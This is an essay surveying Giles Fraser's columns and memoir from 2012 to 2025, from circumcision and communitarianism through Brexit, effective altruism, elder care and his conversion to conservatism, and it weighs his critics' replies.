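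On 17 July Fraser, whose parents had had him circumcised in the Jewish tradition, called the ruling an affront to Jewish and Muslim identity. Readers wrote in calling him a child abuser and comparing male circumcision with female genital mutilation, but most of the arguments were about choice. Fraser answered them soon afterwards in the Jewish Chronicle. He imagined parents who refuse to teach their child any language, because every language carries values the child has not agreed to, and who plan to let the child pick one as an adult. He called this plan mad because a person without a language cannot choose anything. He argued that joining a community of values likewise makes moral choice possible, including the choice to reject that community.

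The comparison would have come easily to a reader of Wittgenstein, who held that words get their meaning from shared practices. It works well against the idea that parents should raise a child without values until the child is old enough to choose some. Theos (2012), a Christian think tank, argued more simply against the court that a circumcised man is still free to leave his religion.

Neither argument addresses the operation itself. Children don't need an operation to learn a language, and Jewish girls enter the same community of values without being circumcised. A critic can therefore accept Fraser's view of upbringing and still hold that a permanent operation should wait until the person can consent to it. Fraser's side can reply that Jewish law sets circumcision for the eighth day of life, so making everyone wait until adulthood would abolish the practice as Jews understand it. That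 shows how seriously a ban would affect Jewish parents, but it doesn't settle whether they have the right to alter a baby's body. The German parliament legalized the practice that December.

### "No, I am not a liberal"

On 20 July, three days after the first circumcision column, Fraser explained his politics in response to the anger it had caused. He rejected liberalism, which he defined as the belief that individual freedom and personal autonomy are "the fundamental moral goods". He was a communitarian, meaning he thought that people get their identity and many of their obligations from their communities. He also accepted the label Blue Labour, after a group in the Labour Party that combines left-wing economics with an attachment to family, faith and place.

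Fraser's main argument was that bankers and cultural rebels share one morality, though they think of themselves as enemies. Bankers want the freedom to make fortunes in the City, cultural rebels want the freedom to live as they please, and both treat choice as the only thing that counts. He blamed Thatcherism, the free-market politics of Margaret Thatcher's governments, for co-opting rebellion without the rebels noticing. In his view, pop songs calling for a fairer society had given way to a "me-first relativism" concerned with sex and shopping. He wrote that religion offends liberals because it tells them that "it's not all about you".

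He had come to this view gradually. In July 2006 he published a Church Times article, *What true liberalism really wants*, whose title suggests he still thought the word "liberalism" worth defending. In December 2009 he attacked a humanist poster campaign that asked adults to let children choose their own beliefs, and compared its organizer to Thatcher. RSA (2011) noted that in October 2011, the month he resigned from St Paul's, he admitted to "shifting instincts" about liberalism.

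The atheist writer Ophelia Benson replied in *Liberalism is all about sex and shopping* that Fraser had confused liberalism with libertarianism. Liberals put individual rights first, she argued, but rights protect other people as well as oneself, and a liberal can care about compassion as much as anyone. In her view, liberalism forbids using a person as an instrument of the greater good, which in practice tends to mean the good of "the conservative men of the 'community'".

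This objection is serious for Fraser in particular because he had spent years campaigning for gay clergy and women bishops against people who also said they were defending a community and its traditions. If community simply comes before the individual, it is hard to see what he could have said to them. He could answer that they had misunderstood what the Christian community was for, which is roughly how he argued over Occupy. But then the community is not the final authority, and he needs a standard for judging it.

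The difficulty came up again in late 2016, when Louise Casey, a senior official, reported to the government on social division. Fraser dismissed the call to integrate as a demand that everyone "pay homage to the real god: the economy", and thanked Muslims for keeping to their way of life. *In defence of Britain's humanist values*, by the theologian Theo Hobson, took the opposite side. Casey was partly worried about women in closed communities, and Fraser's praise for communities that resist liberal capitalism offers little to women who want to leave them.

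### Voting to leave the European Union

On 15 June 2016, eight days before the referendum on European Union membership, Fraser told Guardian readers that he would vote to leave. He was surprised that progressives supported a "remote and undemocratic bureaucracy" which locked in neoliberal economics, meaning policies that favour free markets and limit governments' power to restrain them. The EU's rules on competition and state aid to industry rest on treaties that member states can change only unanimously, so a British government elected to change those rules could not do so by itself.

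This was an old argument on the Labour left, but few of its supporters in 2016 were well known. In the podcast interview *The Sacred #5*, Oldfield (2018) introduced Fraser as one of the few public left-wing intellectuals who had voted for Brexit and defended it.

Left-wing supporters of membership had a strong reply. Britain had chosen Thatcherism for itself at three general elections, and Thatcher's government had helped to create the EU's single market. After a vote to leave in 2016, the powers returned from Brussels would go to a Conservative government. Jeremy Corbyn, the Labour leader and a long-standing critic of the EU, campaigned to stay in partly because EU law protected workers' rights. Fraser's argument holds up as a claim about who should decide, since voters can remove a government at Westminster, but it was much weaker as a forecast of left-wing economics.

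The case for leaving is only loosely connected to the columns of 2012, because a liberal could object to unaccountable officials as easily as a communitarian could. The connection is clearer in a column Fraser wrote after the referendum, which attacked a hotel chain's advertisement urging business travellers to be a "beautiful nomad". The Spectator reported that he saw this dream of a life without boundaries as the worst sort of liberalism, and its writer called the wider revolt against liberalism short-sighted. By then Fraser objected to both economic and personal freedom because he thought they loosened people's ties to a place and to each other. In December 2016 he wrote a column headed "Many of our beliefs are not chosen, we are born into them".

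### Effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out where time and money do the most good. It began in Oxford around 2010, and many of its members pledge at least a tenth of their income. *Intelligence Squared debates effective altruism* (2015) describes a debate between Fraser and one of the movement's founders, the philosopher William MacAskill. MacAskill argued that the best charities do a hundred times more good than typical ones, and that someone may help more people by taking a highly paid job and giving money away than by working for a charity. Fraser argued that people are not algorithms, and that if a friend has just lost someone, the right thing is to sit with the friend, even if the same hours at work would earn money for a good cause.

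Fraser returned to the subject in the Guardian on 23 November 2017 with *It's called effective altruism*, in which he praised the movement for relying on evidence and for caring more about what recipients gain than how donors feel. Treating children for parasitic worms appeals to few donors' emotions, but effective altruists supported it because they thought the evidence was good. Fraser also accepted that the movement's members were sincere.

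Fraser rejected utilitarianism, which he took to be the movement's foundation. Utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. A utilitarian may sacrifice one person's rights for the welfare of many, and has trouble explaining why parents should put their own children first. Fraser also complained that the movement "forces all human need to express itself on a single comparable scale". One of his test cases was a choice between rescuing a child and rescuing a bag of cash that would pay to save several other children, where most people think it monstrous to take the cash.

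Barbara Foster replied in the Guardian that effective altruists could easily dismiss such examples, because they are committed only to using charitable giving as effectively as possible, which isn't utilitarianism. They don't have to leave a child in danger for the sake of a bag of money, or believe that everything can be measured. They need only believe that donors should calculate where they can. John Q similarly observed in *In defence of effective altruism* (2023) that most economic research on welfare and development aid takes the movement's central premise for granted.

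Foster is right that a person can consistently have strict duties to family, friends and a child in danger, and still want the money left over for charity to go as far as it can. Fraser's view has historical support, because the movement's founders first formulated it as an application of consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, as Crary (2021) points out in *Against 'Effective Altruism'*. His objections also still apply to MacAskill's more ambitious advice, since choosing a career for what its salary can fund is a decision about a whole life. The worry about a single scale also remains partly valid, because anyone who compares a charity that prevents blindness with one that prevents deaths needs some common unit, whatever moral theory they hold.

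Fraser seems to have recognised the strength of the reply. He presented a Radio 4 programme on effective altruism on 13 May 2018, and The Tablet's *Giles Fraser on charity and moral choices* (2018) noted that he repeatedly acknowledged that the movement's principles were hard to contest.

When Fraser writes about the bereaved friend and the child in danger, as in his circumcision column and his attack on liberalism, he starts from a person who already has parents, friends and a community, and he distrusts any theory that starts from someone without them. He objects that liberals imagine a free chooser and that utilitarians add up welfare without caring whose it is. But when he complained that utilitarians neglect individual rights, he relied on the principle Benson had used against him in 2012, that nobody may treat a person as a mere instrument of the greater good. He never explained in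 these columns why rights should protect individuals from a utilitarian's calculations but give way to the claims of a community.

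## The memoir "Chosen", UnHerd and Kew, 2018 to 2026

Fraser published a Loose Canon column on 28 December 2017, and he was still introduced as a Guardian columnist in the podcast interview that Oldfield released on 17 January 2018. He probably moved to UnHerd later that year, and he was one of its columnists by February 2019. He has also been an assistant editor there. The Conservative commentator Tim Montgomerie had launched the site in 2017 with money from Paul Marshall, a hedge-fund manager who supported Brexit.

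On UnHerd's podcast *Confessions with Giles Fraser*, Fraser asked guests how their beliefs had shaped them. His guests included Alan Johnson, a postman who became Labour's shadow chancellor, and the Conservative MP Jesse Norman. The Turkish novelist Elif Shafak talked about being a citizen of the world. In UnHerd's *Andrew Sullivan's Confessions* (2019), the British-born political writer described how moving to America had liberated him. These conversations presented uprooted lives more kindly than Fraser's own writing did.

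### "Why won't Remainers talk about family?"

Fraser's most notorious column, which UnHerd (2019) published on 22 February, opens with a story from a friend who was a GP in south London. A woman in her fifties had rung the surgery because her elderly, confused father had soiled himself, and she wanted someone to come and clean him up. When the doctor asked if she had children, and whether she had ever expected the state to change their nappies, she went quiet.

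Fraser then turned to the Evening Standard, edited by the former Conservative chancellor George Osborne, which had asked on its front page who would look after the elderly after Brexit. Fraser answered that their children should, ideally with help from the wider family and the neighbourhood. He complained that many people handed the job to the state, or to a Polish or Spanish care worker who might have left a family behind. Luciana Berger, an MP who had just left the Labour Party, had warned that England could have 28,000 fewer care workers five years after leaving the EU, with relatives facing thousands of hours in "lost earnings". Fraser pointed out that she never used the word "family".

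He blamed social mobility. Britain tells bright working-class children to get out and get on, he argued, and the EU's free movement of workers rests on the same philosophy. Their home towns lose the most energetic young people, and the old end up in care homes or on their own. Another of the doctor's patients was spending Christmas alone among cards from her successful children all over the world. Fraser contrasted her with the Muslim families he had seen in a Pakistani restaurant in Tooting, where grandparents and small children sat at the same tables. He held up such families as an example to everyone else, as he had in his 2016 column on integration. He hoped that Britain would leave the EU without a deal, and that Brexit would bring back "the ability to stay put and care for each other".

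The last step of Fraser's argument is the weakest, because most British people who live far from their parents have moved within Britain or to countries outside the EU, such as Australia, and Brexit would not bring them home. It could only make foreign carers scarcer, in the hope that families would step in. A Church Times article that disagreed with Fraser put the number of unfilled care jobs at 100,000 and said that a sixth of the workforce came from abroad.

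### Who would do the caring

Catherine Bennett objected in the Guardian on 2 March that such duties fall on women. The charity Age UK also disagreed with the column when it published a short report on women carers for International Women's Day. The charity argued that women, especially those looking after both children and elderly relatives, were bearing most of the burden of the crisis in social care.

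The economics writer Frances Coppola made the fullest case, in Coppola Comment's *A lack of compassion* (2019). She wrote that people in their fifties usually have jobs and that many still have children to support. She asked how the woman in the story was supposed to live if she gave up work, and told a reader that the state's allowance for carers was lower than unemployment benefit. Coppola had looked after her own father, who weighed 14 stone. He hid his incontinence from her out of pride, and his nursing home later needed at least two people to wash him. The doctor's comparison with nappies therefore fails on practical grounds and ignores the father's feelings, since a baby isn't humiliated when a parent cleans it.

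Fraser replied that he had meant the whole family, not just its women. The column partly supports him, since it mentions a daughter because a daughter had made the call. But his reply addresses only who ought to help. In practice the work tends to go to whoever lives nearest or earns least, and he offered no way to change that. Coppola had voted Remain and cared for her father during his last two years. Her three brothers, who seldom visited, had all voted Leave. Her family doesn't fit the column's association of Remain with selfishness, though one family proves nothing about voters in general.

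Virginia Moffat, writing for the Christian think tank Ekklesia, accepted that some critics had misread Fraser as anti-women. She had been a paid carer, and had also nursed her dying mother. That had exhausted her, though it lasted only three months and she shared the work with seven siblings. She asked why people should owe care to parents who had abused them. She also doubted that families usually scattered because of ambition. Her grandmother, widowed during the Depression with three school-age children, had moved 200 miles from her relatives to find work, and London councils were now rehousing poor tenants far from their relatives.

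UnHerd (2019) published a reply from a writer who had read the column during a break from their father's hospital bedside, hundreds of miles and a sea crossing from home. The father had a rampant skin disease that nobody had diagnosed, partly because it was hard to see an NHS dermatologist. Even a devoted child can't provide that kind of care.

Much of the reaction was abuse. spiked's *Giles Fraser vs the Remoaner mob* (2019) quoted a tweet calling him a "piece of filth" and accused his critics of taking a general argument as a personal insult. The magazine, which favoured Brexit and immigration, doubted that cleaning up one's own parents was a sign of a strong community. Fraser shared the article and called his opponents a "gleeful mob". Moffat complained that this did nothing to answer people who had done the caring themselves. Blackburn, in *Priest of the Awkward Squad*, thought such storms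 might be meant to stop people confronting difficult questions. The Tablet's *For all Giles Fraser’s intentions, there is no warmth in his words* (2019) judged the column "right and wrong in equal measure".

Fraser was right, at least, that something has gone wrong when a politician can discuss the care of the old and mention relatives only as people who lose wages. His point about migrant carers' own families also deserved an answer, but Coppola quoted it without giving one.

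### From Labour to the Conservatives

On 14 March 2019, three weeks after the family column, Fraser announced on Twitter that he had turned off the news in disgust and applied to join the Social Democratic Party. This small party keeps the name of a group that broke away from Labour in 1981. By 2019 it supported Brexit and combined left-leaning economics with social conservatism, much as Fraser did.

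On 30 May, a week after Labour did badly in the European elections, Fraser published "Who broke the Left?", his explanation of what had happened to the party. Subjective Newsreader's *1 June 2019* (2019) reprints long extracts. Fraser began with Margaret Thatcher, whose governments he said had wiped out a whole pattern of social care, as Henry VIII had when he closed the monasteries. He thought she was a classical liberal rather than a conservative, and that she had confused "freedom from" interference with "freedom to" live a full life. Living a full life, in his view, takes discipline and solidarity that individuals can't provide for themselves.

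According to Fraser, Tony Blair then accepted too much of what she had done, and Labour became an uneasy coalition of liberal city professionals and socialists whose politics came from the factory and the communities around it. When Alastair Campbell, once Blair's press secretary, voted Liberal Democrat that May, Fraser took it as proof of where New Labour's sympathies had always been. He argued that liberalism had survived by hollowing out both of the parties that replaced the Liberal Party, which historians usually say died after the First World War.

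The philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who made the distinction between the two freedoms famous in 1958, was wary of "freedom to" because rulers can use it to impose their idea of a full life on people. Fraser's version depends more on communities than on rulers, but a community can do the same. The column is also hard to reconcile with the one on family. If Thatcher destroyed northern towns by destroying their industries, then many of the young people who left did so to find work, and much less because of a philosophy of getting on.

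Fraser voted Conservative at the general election on 12 December 2019 and said on Twitter that his reasons were antisemitism and Brexit. A week later he published an UnHerd column called "How I became 'Tory scum'". According to its subheading, the establishment's reaction to the referendum result had pushed him towards the Conservatives. He told Premier Christianity in 2021 that he could not have voted for Jeremy Corbyn after what had emerged about antisemitism in Labour. By then the Equality and Human Rights Commission had found that Labour had broken equality law. Fraser also remembered working on a council estate in the West Midlands, where people felt power was incredibly distant, and he called Brexit the most important thing Britain had done in his lifetime.

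In UnHerd's *I don't miss the nastiness of the Left* (2020), Fraser explained that he felt at home among conservatives because of original sin, the doctrine that all human beings inherit a flawed nature which they can't mend by their own efforts. St Augustine developed it in the early fifth century against Pelagius, a British monk who held that God would not command the impossible, so people who fail have no excuse. Fraser saw the modern Left as Pelagian, believing that people and societies can be made good and turning on those who fall short. He thought conservatives were kinder because they expect everyone to fail, themselves included. He admitted that when he was on the Left he had mistaken this pessimism for indifference to people sleeping on the streets. He now thought that conservatives helped them through individual acts of kindness instead of plans to transform society.

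This is a persuasive account of why political purges happen but a much weaker reason to vote Conservative, because original sin applies to bankers and ministers as much as to activists. The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, who was on the Left for much of his life, concluded from the same doctrine that nobody should hold power without checks on it. Fraser partly conceded this when he criticized a recent speech by Boris Johnson, the prime minister, for preaching salvation by free trade. Someone who distrusts grand plans should also have been nervous about a no-deal Brexit, but Fraser had wanted one to "smash the living daylights out of" his opponents' assumptions.

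He explained the change further in later columns. In October 2020 he told UnHerd readers that he had discovered fairly late in life that he was "a natural conservative", and that he hadn't realised it when he was young because he thought Thatcher was a conservative. In June 2021 Fraser (2021) looked back at his membership of the Socialist Workers Party, a small revolutionary group. He remembered the warmth of being right among other people who were right, and said he left because he felt a fraud.

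### "Chosen"

*Chosen: Lost and Found between Christianity and Judaism*, which Allen Lane published on 29 April 2021, begins in the months after Fraser resigned from St Paul's, when he drank too much, his marriage ended and he thought about suicide. During that time the Bishop of London suggested he apply for a job in Liverpool. With time to spare before the interview, he knocked at a synagogue in Toxteth that he knew had some connection to his family.

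The caretaker let Fraser in. Inside, he saw an oil portrait of Samuel Friedeberg, his great-grandfather's brother, who had run the synagogue for more than 40 years. Friedeberg wore a clerical collar and could have passed for an Anglican vicar. Fraser stared at the portrait for ten minutes, then went outside, sat down by the road and wept without knowing why.

Fraser (2021) described the family history in a column that April. The Friedebergs came to England in the reign of George I (1714 to 1727) and settled in Portsmouth, where they faced brutal antisemitism. Over the generations they disguised themselves. Mordechai became Mark, Bilhah became Elizabeth, and Friedeberg became Frampton or Fraser. Fraser's father was sent away from the Blitz to a Christian boarding school in Devon and never talked about being Jewish. His mother, from a working-class home in Leicestershire, admired her husband's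 family and liked to pretend that she was Jewish too. Since Jewish law traces descent through the mother, Fraser was the first in the family who was not a Jew. A canonry at St Paul's should have completed the family's rise into the English establishment, but he had given it up. He wondered whether his Christianity was another disguise.

Fraser argues that Christianity has a similar history. Jesus was a Jew who worshipped at the Temple in Jerusalem, and his first followers were Jews. Within a few generations, Fraser says, the Church was distancing itself from Jews to win favour with Roman culture, and it deliberately forgot its origins. He describes the damage using Sigmund Freud's distinction between mourning, in which people know what they have lost and can grieve for it, and melancholia, in which the loss is buried and leaves a dull unhappiness they can't name. He also draws on the psychoanalysts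 Nicolas Abraham and Maria Torok, who thought a family's secrets could haunt descendants who had never been told them. He therefore calls *Chosen* a ghost story, and he thinks Christians have only just begun to mourn.

The comparison is useful up to a point, since a frightened minority may try to look English much as an ambitious new religion may try to look Roman. But the Friedebergs hid their past to protect themselves, whereas the Church, once it had power, persecuted the people it had come from. Christians also appropriated their Jewish inheritance more than they hid it. In the second century they rejected Marcion, who wanted to drop the Jewish scriptures altogether, and they kept those books while insisting that the Jews had misunderstood them.

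Fraser told Premier Christianity that he had wondered whether Judaism and Christianity were like a parent and child or a divorced couple. The historian Alan Segal had suggested in *Rebecca's Children* (1986) that they were more like twins, because the Judaism of the rabbis also took shape after the Romans destroyed the Temple in AD 70.

Lyle Dennen, a former Archdeacon of Hackney, reviewed the book for the Church Times. In his review, *Chosen*, Dennen (2021) called it beautifully written and thought Fraser's account of the hurts between Christians and Jews "quite brilliant". He saw a link between the book's two halves in Fraser's almost throwaway remark that perhaps he just hadn't fitted in at St Paul's. He was less convinced by the account of the Occupy camp. Fraser says he arrived only 40 minutes before the morning service and had no time to consult the dean before asking the police to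 move. Dennen noted drily that people do have mobile phones. He traced all the cathedral's later troubles to that decision, but this is too strong, because the protesters had arrived the day before and the Chapter made its own choices afterwards.

Prospect's *How Giles Fraser lost and then found himself* (2021) was less enthusiastic. It praised the family history but found it too short, and warned that readers who didn't already like Fraser would see "a light mishmash of theology, Freud and philosophy". It also found it unclear why the resignation had led to such a dramatic breakdown. Fraser's April column offers an answer. If generations of his family had been trying to belong, he lost much more than a job when he left the cathedral.

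The book ends with Fraser baptizing his youngest son in the River Jordan, watched by his wife's Israeli Jewish family. A rabbi had already circumcised the boy, who is Jewish through his mother. Prospect took the scene as a reconciliation, and Fraser called it a healing moment. The scene is also uneasy, since Christians often forced baptism on Jews to make them stop being Jews. Fraser seems aware of this. He told Premier Christianity that he might be passing on "a sort of fault line", but that this was what he had to give. He had defended circumcision similarly in 2012, arguing that parents can't bring up a child from nowhere.

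### Kew

In February 2022 Fraser left Newington after ten years to become vicar of St Anne's, Kew, a prosperous suburb in south-west London. Newington was a mostly black parish. He picked up used needles outside the church there, and said the altar servers wore Nikes. Before the move, he and other clergy criticized the Archbishop of Canterbury's strategy for church growth because they thought it would leave ordinary parishes to decline. Supporters of new kinds of church could reply that attendance in those parishes had been falling for decades.

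Fraser has continued to write about faith for UnHerd, often at Christmas. In a column of 16 December 2021, he recalled one of his first funeral visits as a curate, to a family whose father had died of a heart attack in the car park at work, where nobody found him for several days. The family had torn down the decorations and were sitting on the floor of a cold room. He wrote that Christmas "had been exposed as a lie". On Christmas Day 2025 UnHerd published his "Christmas: the season of magical thinking", with the subheading "There's a reason we long for enchantment". The title echoes *The Year of Magical Thinking*, Joan Didion's memoir of the year after her husband's death.
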